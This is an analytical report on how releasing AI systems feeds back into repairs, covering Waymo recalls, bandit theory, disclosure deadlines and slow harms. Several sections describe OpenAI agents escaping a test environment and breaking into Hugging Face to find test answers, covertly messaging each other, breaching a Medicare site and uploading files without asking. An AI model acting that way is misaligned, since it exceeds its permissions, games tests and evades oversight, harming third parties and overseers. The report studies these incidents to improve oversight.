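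### A reward that nobody wrote down

OpenAI chose to train on thumbs data and could choose to stop. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes how users' preferences can shape the next model without any such decision. Users post some of a model's output on the web, mostly output they are happy with. Developers then collect web text to train the next model, which therefore learns more from the answers people kept than from those they discarded. The paper uses "iterative deployment" only for this cycle, a narrower sense than OpenAI's. The cycle is plausible, since GPT-3.5 learned from web text that people had posted after GPT-3 came out.

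Corrêa and colleagues simulated the cycle with a small language model, Qwen3 4B, and three kinds of planning puzzle. In Blocksworld, the model rearranges stacks of blocks into a target pattern. In Rovers, it schedules robots on Mars that must take samples and pictures and send back the results. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes to their places in a warehouse and can't pull one back out of a corner. Each kind of puzzle had 1,000 tasks of varying difficulty.

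In each round the model attempted every task, and a program that checks plans stood in for the satisfied user. It kept only the attempts that worked, and only the shortest plan when several worked for the same task. The researchers then trained the original model on everything kept so far to produce the next generation, and repeated the process. They ran the experiment three times for each kind of puzzle. The table gives the average number of tasks solved out of 1,000.

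| Puzzle | Original model | First generation | Fifth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 154.0 |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 205.6 |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 96.6 |

Most of the improvement came in the first three generations, and even the fifth failed at about 80% or more of the tasks. The researchers tested each generation on the same tasks that supplied its training material, so some of the gain may come from practice on familiar puzzles. But the fifth generation did more than memorize, since it found many Blocksworld plans with up to 35 steps, which it could not have copied from earlier plans. The original model's successful plans mostly had up to 20.

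Most of the improvement came from selecting which attempts to train on. When the researchers trained on every attempt, good or bad, the fifth generation solved only 79.3 Blocksworld tasks. It gained about a quarter as much as it had with selection, even though it was trained on 4,017 attempts rather than 356.

Corrêa and colleagues prove that this selection amounts to reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, a standard method of that kind, adjusts a model so that rewarded outputs become more likely. If the model has produced N outputs, where output yᵢ answered prompt xᵢ and earned reward Rᵢ, the method moves the model in the direction

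(1/N) × Σ Rᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives output yᵢ to prompt xᵢ, and ∇ log π is the change in the model's internal settings that raises this probability fastest. If the reward is 1 for every output that somebody keeps and 0 for every other, the discarded outputs drop out of the sum. The resulting step is N₊/N times the step that ordinary training on the N₊ kept outputs would take, so it has the same direction but a different length. In the first Blocksworld round, with about 52 successes in 1,000 attempts, N₊/N was about 0.05.

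Text from older models complicates this a little. If a fraction λ of the kept text comes from an earlier model, each output counts with a weight proportional to

(1 − λ) + λ × π_old(y | x) / π(y | x)

If half the text is old, and the old model was three times as likely as the present one to write a certain answer, that answer gets a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. This is twice the weight of an answer that both models were equally likely to write. New models are therefore drawn somewhat toward the answers that old models favored, provided that users liked those answers.

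The paper's safety warning follows from the proof. A developer who trains on such text is rewarding the model by a standard that nobody has written down, and that may conflict with the rewards the developer chose for safety. If the people or tools selecting the text are biased, the bias can build up over generations. Suppose one answer in five is flattering, users post flattering answers twice as often as candid ones, and each new model reproduces the mix it finds on the web. The odds of a flattering answer then double with each release, rising from 1:4 to 4:1 after four releases, when four answers in five are flattering. In practice, other text would dilute the effect, and developers filter their data and train against known faults.

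It is not yet known how strong the effect is in commercial models. The experiment selected for correct plans, a very benign criterion, and did not test anything related to safety. But it does show a difference that the comparison with a bandit misses, which is that a released model can help shape its successor, while a gambler's choice of slot machine doesn't change how the next machine works. Repeated release may therefore produce a fault as well as reveal it, and the developer may see nothing unusual in any single step.

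### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis give the clearest evidence that a released AI system can do well, because injuries per mile are easy to define and the law requires companies to report them. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That rate is 82 per cent lower than the human one, and the rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95 per cent lower.

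Waymo's comparison depends heavily on how it estimated the human crash rate. It took crashes from police records and raised the injury figure to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report. It also adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The company publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation, and its methods have passed peer review. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* provides a more independent view from insurers. It covers about 50 million earlier driverless miles and counts crashes serious enough for a police report. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports the institute's main result as a 68 per cent reduction, though Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in one of the four cities,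 Austin. Both the institute and Waymo found fewer crashes than with human drivers, and the institute's smaller figure does not contradict Waymo's because it used a different measure and a different period.

Before release, Waymo tested its software partly in simulation. In one study it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Later use confirmed that the tests were broadly right about ordinary street driving, but Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths.

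These figures are evidence of how good the system is, but only indirectly of whether releasing it made it better. Waymo pools all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group, so the comparison does not show whether the injury rate fell between versions. It also excludes freeways, where Waymo has had the most trouble repairing faults.

### Waymo's repairs

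On 11 April 2026 a Waymo taxi in the Phoenix area drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. According to The Washington Times (2026), the same thing happened five times on 19 April, and on 18 May seven of the company's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. The cars had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped driving on freeways while it looked for the cause. According to its recall report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company decided on 8 June to issue a recall, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. That was 75 days after the first of these incidents and 38 days after the last.

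The repair did not prevent further incidents in closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites new recall documents that list eight between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" and says it saw a pattern that earlier measures had not fixed. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" but also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and the only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways.

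Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents in closed lanes, so they would not have raised its injury count even if that count included freeways. Injuries can therefore fall while a fault that has not yet hurt anyone remains. The June update may have helped. There were 13 incidents in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, nobody can tell whether the rate rose or fell.

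Waymo has had similar trouble with school buses for longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then set off too early. The regulator had opened an inquiry in October 2025, and Waymo finished updating its fleet in November. In January 2026 the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, began investigating new incidents in Austin. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the update had worked at all, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards.

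Waymo responds that it has received no citation over a school bus since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Later updates may have succeeded where the first had failed, or violations may have continued without anyone issuing a ticket. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta reported six, so people outside the company detected at least some of them.

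Waymo has also changed how its cars respond to people directing traffic, but the change is too recent to judge. It came after a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions and the officer was then briefly hidden from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says that the company completed the update on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

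Waymo's record may contain more failed repairs than OpenAI's simply because more people could notice them, so it would be unfair to conclude from these facts that Waymo is worse at repairs. Passengers, road crews and police can see a car among traffic cones, and regulators can demand an explanation. If one of OpenAI's repairs had failed in the same partial way inside the company, outsiders would have learned of it only if OpenAI told them.

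### Retreat and repair

In all three cases the fastest response was to withdraw. OpenAI restored an old version of GPT-4o within days and paused its long-running model, and Waymo took its cars off the freeways twice. A bandit learner corrects itself in the same way, by switching from a bad option to one already known to be better. Withdrawing worked because the companies had something adequate to go back to, such as last month's model or a taxi service that uses ordinary streets. Waymo could keep its street service running, and keep preventing whatever injuries that service prevents, while it dealt with construction zones on freeways.

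The basic bandit model has no equivalent of a repair, because the gambler never fixes a slot machine. A repaired system is in effect a new option, and the developer needs further trials to find out whether it is better than the old one. The school-bus update reached every car within weeks of the regulator's first inquiry, but a year later the regulator was still asking whether it had worked.

Release therefore corrects a fault most reliably when the fault appears soon, the people affected can recognize it, and the developer can withdraw the system before it does much lasting harm. Checking whether a repair has held also requires a count of cases and a record of how much use produced them. GPT-4o's flattery met the first three conditions quite well but did not meet the fourth at all, because OpenAI counted only approval. Waymo's closed-lane incidents nearly met all four, with only the freeway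 miles missing, but the first repair still failed.

These three cases can't show how often release leads to repairs, because somebody noticed the fault in each of them. Suppose AI systems have 100 faults, 60 of them visible, and developers repair nine out of ten of the visible ones and none of the others. A historian working from post-mortems would find a success rate of 90 per cent, when the true rate was 54 per cent. Companies also choose which incidents to write about, and may prefer those they have already fixed. Public accounts rarely cover the routine faults that an engineer fixes in an afternoon, which may be the most common kind, and this omission biases the apparent success rate downwards. Waymo's crash data are least affected by either bias because the company has to report every crash with an alleged injury. No comparable count exists for chatbots or for models in internal use.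 None of the three cases involved a loss too large to recover from, so they provide no evidence about how well gradual release would work after one.

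## The delay between a failure and its correction

Feedback lag is the time from a failure to a correction that takes effect. It has several stages, and a delay at any of them can make the lag long. OpenAI took five days to release a flattering version of GPT-4o, notice the problem and restore the old version. In another case, it took 83 days to tell the Australian government that one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had broken into a Medicare website.

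After a failure occurs, a person or a monitoring program detects that something unusual has happened, though some harms take years to appear. Somebody then recognizes what it means. The developer discloses the failure, at least to the people it affected. Somebody repairs the fault, and users adopt the repair. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has similar headings for critical safety incidents: detection and triage, then investigation, mitigation and response, then external reporting.

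Adoption took only a day for GPT-4o because OpenAI runs the model on its own servers. A developer that lets people download a model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. If a model damages someone else's system, that system needs repair too, and its owner may not know to start repairing it until the developer discloses what happened.

The harm done in the meantime depends on three quantities:

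failures during the lag = failure rate × use × lag

If a model fails once in 10,000 conversations, has a million conversations a day and goes uncorrected for 90 days, it fails 9,000 times. If use doubles steadily over those 90 days, the total is about 13,000. Limiting use reduces the number of failures as effectively as speeding up the correction. A trial release to a tenth of the users that takes 90 days to correct does as much harm as a full release that takes nine.

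Lag also determines how many new systems a developer releases without the benefit of the lesson:

releases made before the lesson arrives = lag ÷ release interval

If a developer releases a model every three months, a nine-month lag spans three releases. Recent intervals have often been shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, an average of about two months apart. By July 2026 it had reached GPT-5.6, which suggests a similar pace. Anthropic took longer, with 111 days between Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the second half of 2025. At one release every two months, a nine-month lag spans at least four releases.

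Even that may be too low, because some lessons are useful only if they come well before a release. A developer can add a filter in the last week, but can apply a lesson about training data only before training finishes.

### What delay costs a bandit learner

How much delay harms a bandit learner depends mainly on whether the options' true worth stays the same. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that if it does, delay adds a one-off amount to the learner's regret. For each inferior option, this amount is at most the gap in worth between that option and the best one, multiplied by the largest number of results the learner is ever waiting for at once. This is why waiting 100 rounds for each result added 20 units to the learner's losses on option B. The addition would still be 20 units after a million rounds, because old results never go out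 of date.

They also studied an "adversarial" setting, where rewards can change from round to round in any pattern, including the one that misleads the learner most. In their analysis, delay multiplies the regret there. Their method copes with a delay of d rounds by running d + 1 separate learners in rotation, so that each has its last result before its next turn. If a single learner without delay has a regret of at most f(n) over n rounds, the total is at most

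(d + 1) × f(n / (d + 1))

For standard methods, f(n) grows as the square root of n, so the total is √(d + 1) times what it would be without delay. A delay of eight rounds triples the total, because each of the nine learners gets only a ninth of the results and has to make its own mistakes.

Joulani and colleagues could not prove that bandit learners have to pay this much, and it turned out that they don't. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, gave a method whose regret grows in proportion to

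√(kn) + √(D ln k)

where k is the number of options and D is the sum of the delays over all n rounds. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The delay now has a term of its own, so it adds to the regret and no longer multiplies it. However, the term keeps growing. If every result is equally late, four times as many rounds bring four times the total delay and twice the cost, whereas with fixed worths the cost would not have risen at all.

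The release of AI systems falls between these two settings. People who misuse a model adapt to its defences, but nobody arranges all its faults to mislead the developer. The options also don't keep the same value for long, because new models appear every few months. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, studied an intermediate case in which values stay fixed for a while and then change abruptly. After each change, the delay in feedback again leads the learner to make worse choices.

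Suppose that results take 100 rounds to arrive, and that every 100 rounds new models replace both options and the learner starts with a false preference for the worse one. The learner loses 20 units during each wait, so over the ten waits in 1,000 rounds it loses 200 units, the same as the frozen proxy lost. Every result arrives too late to use because the models it describes have already been replaced. This is the worst case, since it assumes that no lesson carries over from one model to the next, but it is still a better warning for a fast-moving developer than the one-off loss of 20 units.

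Vernade and colleagues also found that learning from early signals can reduce the problem. Their example is a website that recommends books. Its operators see at once whether a customer downloads a book, but find out much later whether the customer reads it. Tastes change quickly, so the operators need recent data on downloads. But if the share of downloaded books that people go on to read stays the same, the operators can estimate it from old data. Delay then adds only a one-off loss again, even though tastes keep changing.

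For AI, the early signals would be near misses, such as blocked actions, monitoring alerts and complaints from staff. Airlines and hospitals collect near-miss reports for much the same reason. The method works only if a signal keeps the same meaning from one model to the next. If an alert was harmless with the last ten models, staff will probably treat it as harmless with the eleventh, even though that model may be able to do far more.

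### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find the test answers. One was GPT-5.6, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. The failure happened during testing and internal use, before any public release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives enough dates to show which stage caused most of the delay.

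| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service; they take it offline and block the routes they know of |
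| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
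| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

OpenAI acted quickly once it took the last alert seriously. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, and public disclosure followed within two days. But 54 days had passed since the internal team's first observation, and 22 since the decision that the tests did not have to stop. OpenAI's enquiry of 17 July, made as a possible victim, shows how little it understood at that point.

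Most of the delay was therefore the time it took to recognise the failure. OpenAI had detected related activity three times before the intrusion, but the people who each knew part of what was happening had not combined what they knew. On 27 June responders knew that agents were using an internal service to leave each other messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know on 5 and 6 July that this was happening or why it mattered. OpenAI repaired the service and told its supplier about the flaw, but by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet.

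The delay may also have made the next failure more likely. OpenAI says it trained the research model during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet through the same service. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a feedback loop of misaligned behaviour. A bandit learner loses only reward while it waits for a result, but a developer that keeps training during the wait may also make its next model worse.

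An agent can take thousands of actions during even a short delay. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. That is about one every 12 seconds. OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, six days after the last intrusion.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The qualification about hindsight is partly fair. Suppose a research group gets 500 such alerts a year and five of them precede something serious. Stopping work for every alert would interrupt 99 harmless runs for each dangerous one. But the on-call staff could have passed the June alert to someone who knew about the May observations, which would have taken very little effort.

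The company is now writing such rules, which will set out which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may decide to pause or shut down a system. Unauthorized coordination between agents is on the list, so an alert like the one on 27 June should in future go to more senior people. It is less clear how well the rules will deal with behaviour nobody has yet thought to list.

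Outsiders have not independently examined the slowest part of the process. beSpacific (2026) reproduces a statement from the outside review, in which two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process. Their review can therefore help explain the agents' behaviour, but not why OpenAI took so long to understand what its staff had already seen.

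### Medicare, a false police tip and 19 other cases

The Medicare breach, by contrast, went undetected for weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics site and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a search of billions of past training and test runs.

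On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

So detection took up to 54 days, notification at least another 29, and the government's internal communication nine more, for a total of 92 days. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. But the site's owner did not know about the flaw for the first 83 days, and anyone else who found it could have used it. A mistake in a chatbot's answers can wait for the developer's next update, but only the agency could repair this site. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026)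 apologizes for the breach and concedes that the company "should have handled our response better".

In a smaller case in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. But a spam folder can prevent harm and still leave the developer unaware that its model has done anything wrong.

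*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October. Most were from May or June, and the public found out about those roughly four or five months later. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a group that OpenAI published on 16 September. In one of the six, models had uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services without asking the user, once in October 2025 and once in January 2026. The October upload became public about 11 months later, by which time OpenAI had gone from GPT-5 to at least GPT-5.6.

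OpenAI may have noticed and repaired some of the faults long before it published them, in which case its own delay was shorter than the public's. But other developers and regulators could not learn from a failure they had not heard of. The published cases may also understate the typical delay, because they leave out failures from the same months that nobody has found yet.

### Collingridge's dilemma

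In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a new technology but know too little about its harms to say what needs changing. By the time they know, other things have come to depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Feedback lag makes this difficulty worse. One of Collingridge's examples was the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads, which better roads could solve. By the time the larger problems were clear, people had built their towns and working lives around the car.

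How much lag worsens this dilemma depends on how fast dependence on the system grows. Suppose the disruption caused by withdrawing a system doubles every six months. It would be 1.4 times its initial level three months after release, and eight times that level after 18 months. The same lesson may justify withdrawal at three months but not at 18.

Hosted AI models are easier to withdraw than roads. OpenAI was able to roll back an update to GPT-4o, for example, but that update had been out for only a few days. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the older model objected, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. Switching models took about as much technical work both times, but by August many more people had come to rely on GPT-4o's manner.

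Collingridge's book recommends keeping decisions easy to reverse and actively looking for signs that they were wrong, rather than trying harder to predict harms. This is close to the case for iterative deployment, but it also gives a developer reason to limit how much others depend on a system before the first results are in. A developer that releases a system to everyone and waits for complaints is neither keeping the release easy to reverse nor actively looking for signs that it was a mistake.

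### Deadlines and investigations

OpenAI has responded to slow disclosure mainly by setting target times for publication. In September 2026, after news that its agents had filled a dormant wiki with posts, the company said the industry lacked standards for sharing such incidents and that it was "past time" to define them, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* reports. Under the procedure that Fried and Sabin describe, any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve third parties, go on a slower track. Employees who think a case should be disclosed but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

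The targets would have changed little in the two best-documented cases. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion two days after detecting it, already within the limit of six business days. The Medicare breach was disclosed after a long delay, but it involved a third party and would probably have gone on the slower track. That track makes sense for public disclosure, since publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but that doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the owner, who needs it soonest. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation is complete, which would help if it does so routinely.

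METR is more concerned with diagnosis, and on 28 July it published a proposal for outside investigations after serious incidents. According to The Decoder, the proposal asks companies to log misbehaviour systematically and to have independent researchers lead or closely review an investigation of the worst cases. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In some cases they might remove part of the training data and train again to see whether the behaviour disappears. The aim is to find out what in training produced the behaviour and whether the planned repair would correct it.

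METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. With a new model every two months, the results might come too late for the next one. A narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner, and a company can contain a model while the investigation continues. Zimmert and Seldin's analysis offers some support for acting on the results that have arrived. They show that a learner can stop allowing for a few extremely late results, losing at most one unit for each. That bound holds only because no reward can be below zero, so it doesn't justify ignoring the slow investigation of a severe failure.

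Taking longer to diagnose a failure can also shorten the total lag. Suppose a quick repair takes one week and works half the time, and it takes eight weeks to discover that a repair has failed. A company that keeps trying quick repairs needs ten weeks on average to find one that works. If a six-week investigation leads to a repair that works nine times out of ten, the average falls to about seven and a half weeks. This comparison assumes that the company keeps the model contained during the investigation. If the model stays in full use, the extra failures during those six weeks may outweigh the gain. OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July was a quick one.

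California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Medicare breach would probably not count as a critical safety incident.

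The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting less extreme events. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The article points out that the agents' posts on the dormant wiki don't fit cleanly into any of these categories, although they were the kind of early signal that could help a developer learn.

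Under both sets of rules, reports also go to officials and not to the public. California's emergency office is to publish anonymized summaries once a year, starting in 2027. Another developer could therefore wait up to a year to learn about an incident that the state heard of within 15 days. If that developer releases a model every two months, it might release six in that time.

The deadlines are also limited because they start only when a company discovers an incident. If a five-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, which OpenAI discovered on 12 August, the company would have had to report it by 17 August, 24 days before it sent its email. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery. OpenAI found the breach by searching its old records, which these deadlines did not require, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report.

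## Harms that feedback does not show

Unlike the Medicare breach, which left a trace in OpenAI's records, some harms leave none. A harm can take decades to appear, add a few cases to the many that would have happened anyway, or come from a fault that the developer's own training has made harder to see. People can then release a system, watch it closely and keep overrating it, because the results they collect don't include the harm.

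### Leaded petrol

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, imagines asking a future AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The generator works, and the plans spread. Nobody thinks to ask whether the design could also be used to make a bomb, so the AI has no reason to mention it. Wentworth compares this to leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Its main harm appeared only after decades of large-scale use, so laboratory tests could not have revealed it.

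In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Petrol containing it went on sale in Ohio in February 1923. In October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and more than 30 others fell ill. The makers suspended sales the next spring, and a committee of experts examined 252 people for the US Surgeon General, including drivers and garage workers who handled the fuel. In January 1926 the committee reported no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. But it warned that longer and wider use might cause slower, less obvious diseases, and asked for more research. Scientists paid by the industry did most of that research for about the next 40 years.

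In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued rules to reduce lead in petrol, and new cars soon needed unleaded fuel anyway, because lead ruins catalytic converters. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, closely following the amount of lead in petrol. Cutting back was one of the most informative trials, because it showed how much of the lead in people's blood had come from cars. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive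 in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, an average of 2.6 points each.

This history supports Wentworth's main point. Drivers and manufacturers saw only good results from ordinary use, because a child who lost three IQ points had no symptom that a doctor could trace to passing cars. The history fits the fusion example less well, because people asked the right question in 1925. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the damage would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public noticed. But the country lacked an independent body with the money to keep measuring.

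Lead was also easier to study than the effects of AI are likely to be. It stays in blood, bones and teeth, so researchers can measure how much a child has absorbed, and the additive hardly changed in 70 years. There is no comparable test for how far years of chatbot use have changed someone's judgement, and the chatbots in a 20-year study would be out of use long before it finished.

Even so, cohort studies, which follow the same people for years, can find slow harms. *Association of Childhood Blood Lead Levels With Cognitive Function* (Reuben et al., 2017) draws on a study of about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973, 565 of whom had their blood lead tested at age 11. Each extra 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre was associated with an IQ about 1.6 points lower at age 38, after adjusting for childhood IQ, the mother's IQ and the family's social position. The researchers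 had drawn the blood decades before anyone could make this comparison. A cohort study of AI would also have to start early, while some people still use little of it and before anyone is sure what to look for.

### Harms spread thinly over many people

Diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people that its cause cannot be identified from any single case. If a product raises the yearly risk of an illness by 10 per cent, from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000, and a billion people use it, it causes 10,000 extra cases a year. But about 100,000 users would have fallen ill that year anyway, and no doctor can tell which cases the product caused.

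Researchers can detect the increase only by comparing users with non-users. If p₁ is the yearly risk without the product and p₂ the risk with it, the number of person-years they need in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

A person-year is one person observed for one year. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent if the product is harmless. The 0.84 gives the study 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With the risks above,

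n = 7.84 × 0.00021 / 0.00001² ≈ 16 million

In groups of that size, researchers would expect about 1,650 cases among non-users and 1,810 among users. The gap of roughly 165 cases is 2.8 times its typical chance variation of 59, which is just enough to detect. Larger effects are much easier to detect. If the product doubled the risk, about 235,000 person-years in each group would be enough.

A billion users accumulate 16 million person-years in six days, so a study would have plenty of exposed people. It would be harder to find a comparable group without the product. The few people who avoid a very popular product tend to differ from its users in age, income and health. If those differences alone change the risk of illness by 10 per cent, they can hide the product's effect completely or create a false one, however many people are studied.

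The non-users may also be exposed. Some will use a rival chatbot, and others will have teachers, doctors or friends who rely on one. If half the non-users get the same effect from another product, the difference between the groups halves, and the study needs about 67 million person-years in each group. Researchers could instead compare the whole population before and after the release, but the rates of many illnesses change by 10 per cent over a few years for unrelated reasons.

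A developer can create a clean comparison group only if it acts before everyone has the product or feature. For example, it could offer a new feature to 100 million randomly chosen users and make another 100 million wait two months, which would give nearly 17 million person-years in each group. Researchers would still need users' consent to link their accounts to medical records, and they would see only harms that appear within two months.

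The 16 million figure also depends on counting rare events. Researchers need far fewer people if they can measure everyone on a graded scale, as the Dunedin study did with IQ. About 1,600 people in each group are enough to detect an average shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, or 1.5 IQ points. A small effect on most people is therefore much easier to find than a large effect on a few.

### Chatbots and mental health

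The best-known figures on chatbots and mental illness come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025, so 0.07 per cent would be about 600,000 people and 0.15 per cent nearly 1.3 million.

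These numbers measure how many users are in trouble, but not whether ChatGPT made them worse, helped them or made no difference. Any service with 850 million weekly users will have many who are in crisis, because mental illness is common. In the US government's household surveys, about 5 per cent of adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year.

OpenAI acknowledges that even the prevalence of a health condition among users is hard to measure. If 1 user in 10,000 has the condition, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those users but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest, it will flag 90 users correctly and about 1,000 wrongly in every million. A small change to the detector could therefore shift the estimate more than a real change in users' health would.

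OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. This reduction is useful evidence of a repair, but it measures what the model wrote, not how users fared afterwards. The experts who graded the responses agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Later studies address cause more directly. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They classed 28 patients (0.013 per cent) as having psychosis linked with chatbot use. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64 per cent of these cases and had rarely set off new ones. However, *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta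 and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of new-onset psychosis in a 26-year-old.

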